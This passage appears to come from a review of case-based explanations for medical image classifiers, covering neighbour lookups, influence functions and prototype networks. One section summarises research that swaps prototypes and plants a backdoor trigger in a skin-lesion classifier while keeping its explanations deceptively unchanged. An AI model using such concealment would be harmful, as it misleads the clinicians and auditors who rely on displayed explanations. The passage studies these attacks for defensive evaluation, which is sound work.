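Suppose a system explains each prediction by showing the nearest stored photograph, and the same photograph is nearest to 20 test images. The classifier predicts melanoma for 15 of them and nevus for 5. Consistency is 15/20, or 0.75, for each image in the first group and 5/20, or 0.25, for each image in the second. The average is (15 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25)/20, or 0.625. Someone who knew only which photograph was shown, and guessed "melanoma" at random three times out of four and "nevus" otherwise, would match the classifier's prediction 62.5% of the time on average.

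Sufficiency is stricter because it covers every image to which the explanation applies, even if the system gave that image a different explanation. A stored case could "apply" to every image within some fixed distance of it. Suppose the 20 images are all within that distance, along with 10 others that have a different nearest case, and the classifier predicts melanoma for 2 of these 10. It then predicts melanoma for 17 of the 30 images. Sufficiency is 17/30, or 0.57, for each of the 15 original images predicted to be melanoma, and 13/30, or 0.43, for each of the other 5. The average over the original 20 is 0.53.

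High consistency doesn't prove that the retrieved cases produced the prediction. A label-matched lookup has perfect consistency because it retrieves a stored melanoma only after the model has predicted melanoma. Any two patients who get the same case therefore have the same prediction, even though the case had no part in it. Measuring sufficiency with a fixed distance can expose this, because the model may classify some images close to that melanoma as nevi.

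Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that a person can't easily check that a case is the nearest one without access to the whole set. A dermatologist can see that a stored photograph resembles the patient's, but not whether the collection contains a closer one with a different diagnosis. The alternative is to claim only that the case lies within a stated distance of the patient's, which anyone with the two embeddings can check. This claim is weaker because many other cases may also lie within that distance.

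Both measures need a lot of test data, because an explanation that occurs only once provides no evidence, and the paper's estimator counts it as zero. Few patients would share exactly the same five neighbours, so a plain vote over five cases could get an estimate near 0 even though its true consistency is perfect. In one of the paper's experiments, on a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach 0.9, when the true value was 1. Measuring consistency on the single nearest case is more practical.

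The results also depend on who the patients are. When Dasgupta and colleagues split one dataset into two populations, a different explanation method was the most consistent in each. A hospital should therefore measure consistency on its own patients instead of relying on figures from elsewhere.

### Why a close case can get the opposite prediction

The earlier example used cosine similarity, but two similar images can also get opposite predictions when similarity is measured by ordinary distance. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the classifier multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0, then adds the results to get a score. A positive score means melanoma and a negative score nevus.

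| Image | Embedding | Distance from the patient's image | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | (0.1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Stored case P | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | −1 |
| Stored case Q | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | +1 |

A search by distance returns P, which the classifier labels a nevus. Q differs from the patient only in a number that the classifier ignores, so it gets the same score as the patient, but it lies more than four times as far away as P. Cosine similarity would happen to rank Q first here.

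Poché and colleagues describe several ways to make the distance between cases depend on the model. One, called COLE, compares how much each feature contributed to the prediction instead of the features themselves. In the example, the contributions are (1, 0) for the patient, (−1, 0) for P and (1, 0) for Q. Q is now at distance 0 and P at distance 2, so the search returns Q.

This makes the retrieved case more faithful to the classifier, but it can make it less useful to a doctor. Q may look nothing like the patient's lesion, for the same reason that QuantX can retrieve lesions that look different but have equal scores. COLE also depends on a good measure of each feature's contribution. Contributions are simple to measure for this two-number classifier, but Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether such measures capture what deep networks do.

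Even a perfectly faithful neighbour vote explains only part of the computation. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep the Faith* that the neighbours show what contributed to a prediction, but not how the network transformed the image to reach it.

### Which training cases shaped the prediction

A classifier also depends on the cases it learned from, and the most important of these may not be the ones that look most like the patient. Training-data attribution tries to find the important cases by estimating how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). The direct method is to retrain the model without that example, but testing each of 10,000 training cases this way would take 10,000 retrainings.

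Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. For a training case z and a patient's image z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g, the gradient, describes how the error on an image changes with each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. The influence is large when training on the case and training on the patient's image would change the weights in the same direction, especially if moving the weights in that direction has little effect on the average training error.

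Representer points show most clearly how influence differs from similarity. If the last layer was fully trained with a standard penalty on large weights, the model's score for an image is the sum of αᵢ(hᵢ · h) over all training cases. The term hᵢ · h measures how similar the embeddings of training case i and the new image are, and αᵢ depends on how much error the model still makes on case i. A case with a similarity of 0.9 but an α of only 0.02, because the model makes little error on it, would add 0.018 to the score. A case with a larger error, a similarity of 0.3 and an α of 0.5 would add 0.15, about eight times as much.

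Another method, TracIn, estimates influence by combining information from copies of the model saved during training, according to *dattri* (2024), a software library for such methods. TRAK compresses the gradients and can average over several trained models. *MAGIC* (2025) treats attribution as predicting how the model's behavior would change with different training data.

Influence and similarity sometimes pick the same cases. *TRAK* (2023) shows the most influential training examples for a few test inputs, and most are similar to the input in content and belong to the same class. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that the most influential training image, apart from the target itself, could be a near-duplicate of the target. In a clinic, an earlier photograph of the same mole might well rank first by both measures.

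Hanawa and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked training case belonged to the class the model had predicted. Averaged over their experiments, the rate was 89% for cosine similarity in the last layer and 37% for influence functions. Influence functions kept returning the same few training cases with unusually large gradients, regardless of the test image. A doctor would often find these cases baffling, but they may still have been important to the model's predictions, since an odd or mislabeled case can affect many of them.

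The cosine similarity of gradients did best in this test, returning a case of the predicted class 99.6% of the time. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this method, arguing that people will distrust a model if its explanation seems illogical. But such close agreement with the prediction is a drawback for a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis, as it is with a label-matched lookup.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions more directly. They trained one language model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether influence functions identified those sentences when the first model used the pattern or fact. The retrieved examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Researchers could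 run a medical version by training one skin classifier with nail melanomas and one without, then checking whether influence functions retrieve the nail melanomas.

The fast methods can also miss the cases that the exact calculation would pick. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compared TRAK with true influence on a simple image classifier. For the shortest lists of influential training images, TRAK matched the true list exactly for 68 of the 100 test images with the lightest compression and 26 with the heaviest. Longer lists had few or no exact matches.

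Another problem is that training on the same data can yield different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One example had a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected inconsistent sets of examples across repeated runs.

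Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared how much a model's output varies by chance with how much it varies with the choice of training data. They retrained models on random portions of the training data, several times for each portion. For a typical image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. On two text tasks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

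When the model is retrained R times for each portion of data removed, chance variation reduces the measured correlation between predicted and actual effects by a factor of √(1 + 3.43/R). Even a perfect attribution method would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.48 with one retraining per portion and 0.77 with five. These experiments removed whole portions of the data, so the effect of a single case would presumably be even harder to detect.

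Averaging over many retrainings reduces the noise, but the result then measures how much a case matters to models trained this way in general. An auditor usually wants to know how much it mattered to the one model the hospital ran.

Similarity search can be less stable than methods that estimate the influence of training examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured stability across training runs and saved copies of models for tabular data. The scores were 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for similarity of the models' internal representations. These figures look better than those of Panda and colleagues, but they come from different models and a different measure of stability. *From Behavior to Provenance* also notes that two stable methods can disagree about which examples mattered.

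Medical work on attribution is at an early stage. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes explanations based on training examples as "still evolving". *Enhancing Autism Detection Through Gaze Analysis Using Eye Tracking Sensors* applies attribution to a network that detects autism from eye movements. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence in vision-language models on three tasks, including reading chest X-rays. It ranks the training examples by influence with and without the image in the input. In the most extreme result, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.797, meaning the order was close to reversed. For a model that takes both an X-ray and text, the list of influential cases may therefore depend heavily on whether the image was included.

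### What a lookup can still tell a doctor

Defenders of post-hoc lookup can accept all this and still argue that a doctor mainly wants to know what the patient has. If most biopsied lesions that resemble the patient's were harmless, that is evidence about the patient even if the classifier didn't use them. Poché and colleagues make the related point that searching by the raw input gives a "data-centric" analysis, with little information about the model's internal workings.

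On this view, the neighbours are a second opinion, and the screen should present them that way. *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* comes close to this by plotting a neural network's prediction of a patient's disease activity together with the average and spread predicted from the most similar patients. A doctor can see from the plot when the two disagree, but could not see this from five unlabeled photographs next to a score.

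The second opinion is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 lesions that the classifier calls melanoma are melanoma. If a neighbour vote from a separate network is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, it will agree with 64 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Agreement then raises the chance of melanoma from 80% to 64/68, or 94%. If the vote instead uses the classifier's own embedding, and agrees with 75 of the correct predictions and 15 of the wrong ones, agreement raises the chance only to 75/90, or 83%.

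Searching with the classifier's embedding ties the retrieved cases more closely to the model but makes them more likely to repeat its errors. Cases found with a separate network are better independent evidence, although they reveal less about the model. Either choice can be reasonable, but a developer who uses a separate network shouldn't describe the cases as the reason for the prediction.

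## Testing whether prototype networks reason the way their displays suggest

Prototype networks build the comparison with stored examples into the classifier, instead of looking up cases after the prediction. They score a new image by its similarity to a fixed set of examples taken from training images, and they display which part of the image matched which example. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) to identify bird species.

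A doctor who sees such a screen will probably assume that the network computed its score from these similarities and that the highlighted part of the image produced them. ProtoPNet's design guarantees only the first of these.

### How ProtoPNet computes a score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network that turns a photograph into a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 locations in the grid holds a small embedding, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each bird species ten prototypes.

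For each prototype p, the network computes the squared distance to every location z and keeps the smallest one, d = min ‖z − p‖². It then turns this distance into a similarity:

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the result finite when d is 0. A final linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the products for each class.

Suppose a prototype network for skin lesions has two melanoma prototypes and two nevus prototypes, ε is 0.0001, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

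| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Melanoma 2 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Nevus 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Nevus 2 | 3.0 | 0.29 |

The network gives melanoma a score of 3.09 and nevus a score of 1.39, then converts these scores into a melanoma probability of 0.85. Without the prototype Melanoma 1, the probability would be 0.33. A reader who has the similarities and weights can run this removal test by hand, as with a neighbour vote.

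Each prototype is a list of numbers, so training includes a step that ties it to a picture. Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each image has a location close to some prototype of its own class and far from those of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest location in any training image of the same class, which lets the screen show that image. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer.

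Replacing the prototypes could make the predictions less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction made with enough confidence won't change if the prototypes move only a little and certain other conditions hold. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes.

Chen and colleagues contrast their explanations with post-hoc ones because theirs "are actually used during classification". This is true of the similarity scores. According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, people also consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is simple enough to analyse and its prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The claim about prototypes is much harder to establish, since it depends on what the network encodes at each location.

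### Versions for mammograms, chest X-rays and EEG

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to breast masses on mammograms. The unmodified version had reached high validation accuracy, but its prototype maps highlighted parts of the image with no medical relevance. The team therefore had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 images, and penalised the network during training when a prototype's map highlighted other areas.

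IAIA-BL has 11 prototypes for three kinds of mass edge: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) and spiculated (with spikes). For each prototype, it averages the match scores of the nine best-matching locations out of 196 instead of using only the best one. A second layer computes a malignancy score as −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated, and converts it into a probability. So a radiologist can see that a mass scored high because the network rated its edge as spiculated, and can disagree with that rating.

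The constraint seems to reduce performance little, if at all. On 78 test images, the constrained network's area under the curve for the type of edge was 0.951, against 0.947 for an ordinary network. For malignancy it was 0.84, against 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. With so few images, these differences are quite uncertain.

Chest X-rays have a different problem, because signs of disease vary so much in size. An enlarged heart fills a large part of the image, while a nodule may be a small spot. *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) predicts a region for each prototype, called an occurrence map, and averages the features within it before comparing them with the prototype. Each of 14 diseases has three prototypes, and only those three count toward its score. The mean area under the curve was 0.820, compared with 0.792 for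 the best version with patches of a fixed size. For hernia, the figures were 0.896 and 0.714.

*ProtoEEGNet* (2023) does the same for EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It compares each recording with learned examples of the brief discharges that indicate epilepsy. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists other versions for COVID-19 and dementia.

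### Why the highlighted patch can be wrong

To draw the highlight, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5% of values. This assumes that the bottom-right location of the grid describes the bottom right of the photograph.

The assumption often fails because of the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a given location. Wolf and colleagues point out that in the networks ProtoPNet usually builds on, every location's receptive field grows to cover the whole image after a few layers. The numbers at a bottom-right location may then come from any part of the image.

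Wolf and colleagues prove that the assumption has no general basis with a network of just two layers. The input is a 3 × 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is 1 and the rest are 0. Each layer slides a 3 × 3 filter over its input, and the filter copies whatever is at its own top-left corner. The first layer therefore moves everything one step down and to the right, so the 1 lands in the centre. The second layer does the same but moves the filter two steps at a time, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid:

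```
Input      After layer 1    After layer 2
1 0 0      0 0 0            0 0
0 0 0      0 1 0            0 1
0 0 0      0 0 0
```

Only the top-left pixel mattered, but enlarging the final grid to 3 × 3 highlights the bottom right of the image. Changing the bottom-right pixel to any other value would not change the final grid.

One counterexample shows that the highlight can be wrong, but not how often. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to shift everything toward one corner. Many highlights may be roughly right in practice, but a doctor can't tell from the screen which ones are.

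The proof also changes how to read the results for IAIA-BL. Barnett and colleagues found that, of the 5% of pixels IAIA-BL highlighted most, 94% lay on the mass and 41% on the part of the edge that the radiologist had marked, compared with 51% and 24% for plain ProtoPNet. Both this measure and the penalty used in training rely on the enlarged map. The network could therefore have learned to put its highlights on the mass while still using information from elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues list IAIA-BL as the only method in their comparison whose explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning, but this guarantee covers the similarities and weights, not the highlights. XProtoNet also enlarges its occurrence maps for display.

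Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies a set of axioms, or formal requirements, from earlier work on explaining networks. ProtoPNet's last layer satisfies them with respect to its inputs. The way ProtoPNet explains an image breaks four:

| Axiom | What it requires | How ProtoPNet breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy | A pixel that can't affect the output gets no credit. | In the example, the bottom-right pixel gets credit. |
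| Completeness | The credits add up to the difference in the output. | The map gives credit for every location, but the distance comes from only one. |
| Sensitivity | A pixel that changes the output gets some credit. | Keeping only the top 5% removes credit from pixels that matter. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its credits. | The logarithm comes between the distances on the map and the class score. |

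The Linearity violation is the easiest to fix, by leaving out the logarithm. The other three violations concern the map, so fixing them requires a different way of assigning credit to pixels.

### Assigning credit with Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues propose a method called ProtoPFaith, which drops the logarithm and computes Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are pixels. For n pixels, the credit of pixel i is

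ψᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where S runs over all groups of pixels without i, and f(S) is the output when a neutral value replaces every pixel outside S.

Suppose an image has only two regions, A and B. The output is 0 with both covered, 2 with only A visible, 1 with only B visible and 5 with both visible. Uncovering A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after B, so A's credit is the average, 3. Uncovering B adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after A, so B's credit is 2. The credits add up to 5, as Completeness requires. In the two-layer example, the top-left pixel would get all the credit.

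A full calculation would need an impossible number of runs for a real image because the number of pixel groups doubles with each added pixel. ProtoPFaith uses an approximation, which still took about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. That is too slow for a clinic that wants an explanation with each prediction, but an auditor could probably use it for a single disputed case.

Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on the training image that each prototype came from, whose distance to the prototype is 0. They blanked out the pixels one at a time, starting with those the map ranked most important, and measured how far the distance moved from 0. A more negative score means the pixels mattered more.

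| Images | Network | ProtoPNet's maps | ProtoPFaith's maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | ConvNet | −0.0014 | −8.82 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | ResNet | −0.00001 | −31.91 |

Blanking out the pixels ProtoPNet had ranked highest hardly changed the distance. This result is more important than the one Wolf and colleagues emphasize, that ProtoPFaith did better by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment. The exact factor means little when one of the numbers is nearly zero, and ProtoPFaith also had an advantage because it assigns credit by replacing pixels, as the test does.

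On the chest X-rays of pneumonia patients and healthy people, almost all of ProtoPNet's prototype highlights were in the background. ProtoPFaith's maps covered parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine. They were spread over too much of the image to crop into a small prototype patch. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that these maps are harder to interpret, and leave open how to make explanations both faithful and easy to understand.

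The prototypes also exposed a flaw in one network. This ResNet, trained on the chest X-rays, could have learned seven different prototypes for each of its two classes, but it learned only one for one class and two for the other. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was still 79.8%, which gave no sign of the problem. Wolf and colleagues noticed it by looking at the prototypes, which have no equivalent in an ordinary classifier, and they advise against using this network in a clinic.

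### When the network and the doctor see different similarities

Even a highlight in the right place doesn't explain why the network scores two patches as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people also score as similar. They tested both conditions on bird photographs.

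In one experiment, researchers took photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They added noise, too faint for people to see, that was designed to move the match elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than before. It still named the right species in every photograph used, so only the explanation was wrong.

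This noise is unlikely to occur by accident, because someone has to compute it using the network itself. The other experiment is more worrying for hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen when images come from different sources. They then tested the network on photographs of these species with and without compression. The two versions looked almost identical to people, but without compression the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, while the screen showed a part of one bird matched to a similar part of another.

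The colour cast from one clinic's camera in the earlier dermatology example would have the same effect. Hoffmann and colleagues expect that other noise, such as that in MRI and ultrasound, could also cause such failures, but they did not test medical images. They found that training on altered images made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

### Replacing the prototypes and hiding a trigger

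Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of trained bird classifiers with pieces of car photographs. The classifiers used ProtoViT, a newer design that compares groups of up to four small patches. The attack replaces each stored prototype with the car patches whose embeddings are most similar to it, then adjusts the last layer.

The best of the three classifiers fell from 87.2% accuracy with bird prototypes to 85.7% with car prototypes. The other two fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. One of the classifiers with car prototypes recognised a small seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight. The similarity score was 3.23 out of a possible 4.

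The proof by Chen and colleagues helps explain this result because it implies that moving the prototypes slightly need not change the predictions. If a car patch lies near a bird prototype in the embedding, the network can compute nearly the same thing with either one, even though the displayed picture changes completely. The picture is therefore only one of many that could represent the same numbers, and a reader who names the shared feature ("a dark, round eye") is guessing.

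Prototypes from the wrong bird species would be harder to notice than cars, which nobody would use in a real bird classifier. The best classifier still reached 85.6% with prototypes from species it had never been trained to recognise. A radiologist might have just as much trouble noticing that some small grey patches came from the wrong disease.

Baniecki and Biecek also attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network without the replacement step, in a medical application. They trained it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then carried out a backdoor attack by training it further on copies of the images with the opposite label and a small pattern, the trigger, in one corner, while keeping the explanations close to the original ones.

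For skin lesions, the most vulnerable version changed its prediction for 91.0% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. A variant of the attack that let the explanation change to supply misleading evidence for the new prediction succeeded for 97.3% of images. In some cases, the only visible difference was one additional plausible-looking match. The score still came from the prototypes, but the display did not show that the trigger had caused the change.

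Inspecting all the prototypes in advance would not reveal the backdoor either, because none of the images used to illustrate them contains the trigger. The attack requires control over the training, so it matters most when a hospital gets a model from a source it can't vouch for. Baniecki and Biecek note that medical images also contain natural triggers, which are features that coincide with a diagnosis without causing it.

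They also checked whether PIP-Net can tell when an image is unlike anything in its training data, which its developers had reported as a strength. The skin and bone models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never declined to classify an unfamiliar image.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes help people visualise and question a network, but give no more assurance that its predictions are correct than an ordinary classifier would. They recommend considering concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features and then base the diagnosis on them. But they knew of no work that had tested those models against backdoors.

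### What later designs have repaired

One direct remedy for the misplaced highlight is to limit how much of the image each location depends on. *This actually looks like that* (2024) does this with Proto-BagNet, a network that detects drusen, small deposits under the retina. Each location depends only on a small patch of the photograph, so the displayed patch contains everything that could have affected the match. On the same task, ProtoPNet's prototypes covered almost the entire retina. The 2024 paper also rejects the usual rectangle around the top 5% of pixels as unfaithful, even for Proto-BagNet, and shows the fixed patch instead. Small patches suit small deposits but would presumably work less well for detecting an enlarged heart.

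Other repairs are meant to make the prototypes more meaningful. Baniecki and Biecek say that a method by Pach and colleagues (2025) improves interpretability by aligning prototypes with parts of the object and separating colour from other visual features. This could help with some of the matches in Baniecki and Biecek's own experiments, where blue parts of birds matched blue parts of cars.

The most informative medical repair is ProtoEEG-kNN, described in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a ProtoPNet and then discarded its learned prototypes, which in effect turned the network into a nearest-neighbour vote. The system compares a new EEG recording with all 12,411 training recordings and averages the labels of the ten most similar. Each label is the share of eight experts who saw an epileptic discharge in that recording.

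The change improved the predictions, raising the area under the curve from 0.866 to 0.876 and R² from 0.207 to 0.529. R² measures how well the score tracks the share of experts, with 1 being perfect.

Tang and colleagues also had five experts rank four possible matches for each of 100 recordings, without telling them which method had chosen which match. The percentages show how often the experts ranked each method's match as the most similar:

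| Source of the match | Ranked most similar |
| --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet's learned prototypes | 5.2% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% |
| Deep kNN, another neighbour method | 37.0% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% |

The learned prototypes did worse than a random recording with the same label, even though that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the final system. This is probably because a limited number of prototypes can't cover the variety of discharges. The ranking included only recordings in which at least three quarters of the experts had seen a discharge, so it doesn't show how good the matches are in doubtful cases, where a doctor would need them most.

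ProtoEEG-kNN also embeds each of a recording's 37 channels separately, so one channel can't affect the similarity computed for another. Proto-BagNet's small patches do the same for locations. ProtoEEG-kNN then weights the channels by running an existing classifier on each one with all the others blanked out.

Removing these weights and some simple signal statistics barely changed accuracy (81.09% instead of 81.15%) and slightly raised the area under the curve, to 0.885. Tang and colleagues kept both because the matches looked much closer with them, though they support this with examples, not with a ranking by the experts. A developer comparing only predictive performance would have had little reason to keep the version whose matches looked closer.

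## Checking the reference cases and the measure of similarity

A neighbour vote can be perfectly faithful and still mislead a doctor. Suppose five stored photographs labeled melanoma give a patient a score of 1.00. They are good evidence about the patient only if the labels are right, the photographs are close to the patient's because of the disease, and the reference set has enough cases of the patient's actual condition.

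### How similar retrieved scans look to radiologists

In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a search system for chest CT scans of people with obstructive lung disease, in which narrowed airways make it hard to breathe out. The system measures the amount of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the damaged areas, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels near the lung surface. It compares scans by the cosine distance between these measurements.

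For each of 50 scans, the team retrieved five from a reference set of 600. Two radiologists rated each retrieved scan from 1 to 5 without knowing how the system had ranked it. A 5 meant that all the features they compared were similar, and a 4 meant that two or three were.

Overall, 64.8% of the ratings were 4 or 5, but the share was 53.2% for one radiologist and 76.4% for the other. Their weighted kappa was only 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings of 4 or 5 also became less common down the list, falling from 81% for the closest scan to 50% for the fifth closest.

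These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. The 50 scans were follow-ups of patients whose lungs had looked stable for about three years, and each patient's earlier scan was in the reference set. The system put that earlier scan in the top five for 34 of the 50 patients, according to the paper's text (its table gives 33), so about 34 of the 250 retrieved scans were of the same patient. If both radiologists gave all of those a 4 or 5, the share of other people's scans with those ratings was about 59%.

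The ratings also don't show whether the retrieved patients had the same diagnosis. Everyone in the reference set had been enrolled as a patient with obstructive lung disease, and the radiologists judged emphysema and airway walls, which are mostly what the system measures.

### Looking alike without sharing a disease

A chest X-ray shows the whole chest, but the disease may occupy only a small part of it. *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A radiologist ranked ten stored X-rays by how well they matched a patient's in disease and severity. The X-ray that looked most like the patient's overall ranked last.

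Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested this on a larger scale with 18 public foundation models, which are networks trained once on a large collection and reused for many tasks. A radiologist chose which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. Each model's choice was the one with the smaller cosine distance to the third. Across 300 comparisons, the models' choices matched the radiologist's 42.7% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. A second radiologist, who judged 100 of the comparisons, agreed with the first on 73. Choosing between two given X-rays is a different task from finding the closest among thousands, so the nearest neighbours may be better matches than this result suggests.

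A retrieval test on CT scans was almost as discouraging. In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) gave five models a scan with a known abnormality and had them rank 100 others, only one of which had the same abnormality. The matching scan ranked in the top ten 10.5% to 13.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from a random order.

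Yet classifiers trained on features from the team's own model detected the same 18 abnormalities with an average area under the curve of 0.870. The features clearly encoded the abnormalities, but the abnormalities had little effect on the cosine similarity of whole scans. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues suggest that the scanner, the scanning protocol, the patient's demographics and how much of the body was imaged may affect similarity more. They find no evidence to support searching by whole-scan similarity in clinical practice and recommend keyword searches instead.

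That conclusion seems right for general-purpose embeddings of whole scans, but not for every system. Tschandl and colleagues' neighbour vote worked well on close-up photographs of single lesions, using a network trained on diagnoses. What counts as similar also depends on the task. Spada and colleagues point out that a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about the form of a lesion, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its volume has changed. They know of no system that lets the user choose which kind of similarity to use.

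### Neighbours from the same hospital

Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a recognisable signature on their images. Foundation models learn patterns that recur in their training images, including these signatures. Two slides can therefore be measured as similar because the same hospital prepared them.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with a robustness index:

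R = (number of neighbours with the same disease) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

The index is based on the 50 nearest neighbours of each image. It divides the number of neighbours that share the image's disease by the number that share its hospital, with both counts added up over all images. If, on average, 30 of the 50 share the disease and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Of ten pathology models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score the paper discusses, 0.74.

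The index can be misleading on its own. The test images came from five cancer types and five hospitals, in proportions that give a randomly chosen neighbour about a 21% chance of sharing an image's cancer type and the same chance of sharing its hospital. An embedding that picked neighbours at random would therefore score 1, higher than nine of the ten models. Anyone using the index should also report the two shares separately.

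De Jong and colleagues' analysis of errors is more informative. They took images that a neighbour vote had assigned to the wrong cancer type and checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% would have come from the same hospital as the image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital.

A model can judge images similar because they come from the same hospital and still do well on an ordinary accuracy test. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured the average distance from each image of lymph node tissue to two groups: the five nearest images of the same tissue type (tumour or normal) from another hospital, and the five nearest of the other type from the same hospital. In a sound embedding, tissue type should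 matter more than hospital, so the first group should be closer. Across 20 models, the second group was at least as close for between 9.2% and 99.3% of the images, depending on the model.

Hibou-L, the model with the 99.3% figure, still told tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 97.1% in a neighbour vote, because each hospital had supplied both kinds of tissue and a tumour image could be matched with other tumour images from its own hospital. The vote would be much less reliable for a hospital that had supplied only tumours. The hospital was less of a problem on two other tissue collections. For the typical image, it outweighed the tissue type in only one of the 20 models on one collection and in none on the other.

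When the Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres, in 2026, it described a model that called a clearly malignant piece of tissue normal because the tissue came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Using the 20 foundation models in the benchmark, researchers could identify the hospital a sample came from with 88% to 98% accuracy.

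Radiology and blood-cell models also record where an image came from. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues correctly predicted which of 15 manufacturers had made the X-ray machine for 85.7% of images, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that the scanner was at least as easy to identify as the cell type from the embeddings of 11 blood-cell models. But how easily it could be identified did not predict which models generalized best to new data. Scanner information in an embedding therefore justifies examining the neighbours but does not prove that they are bad.

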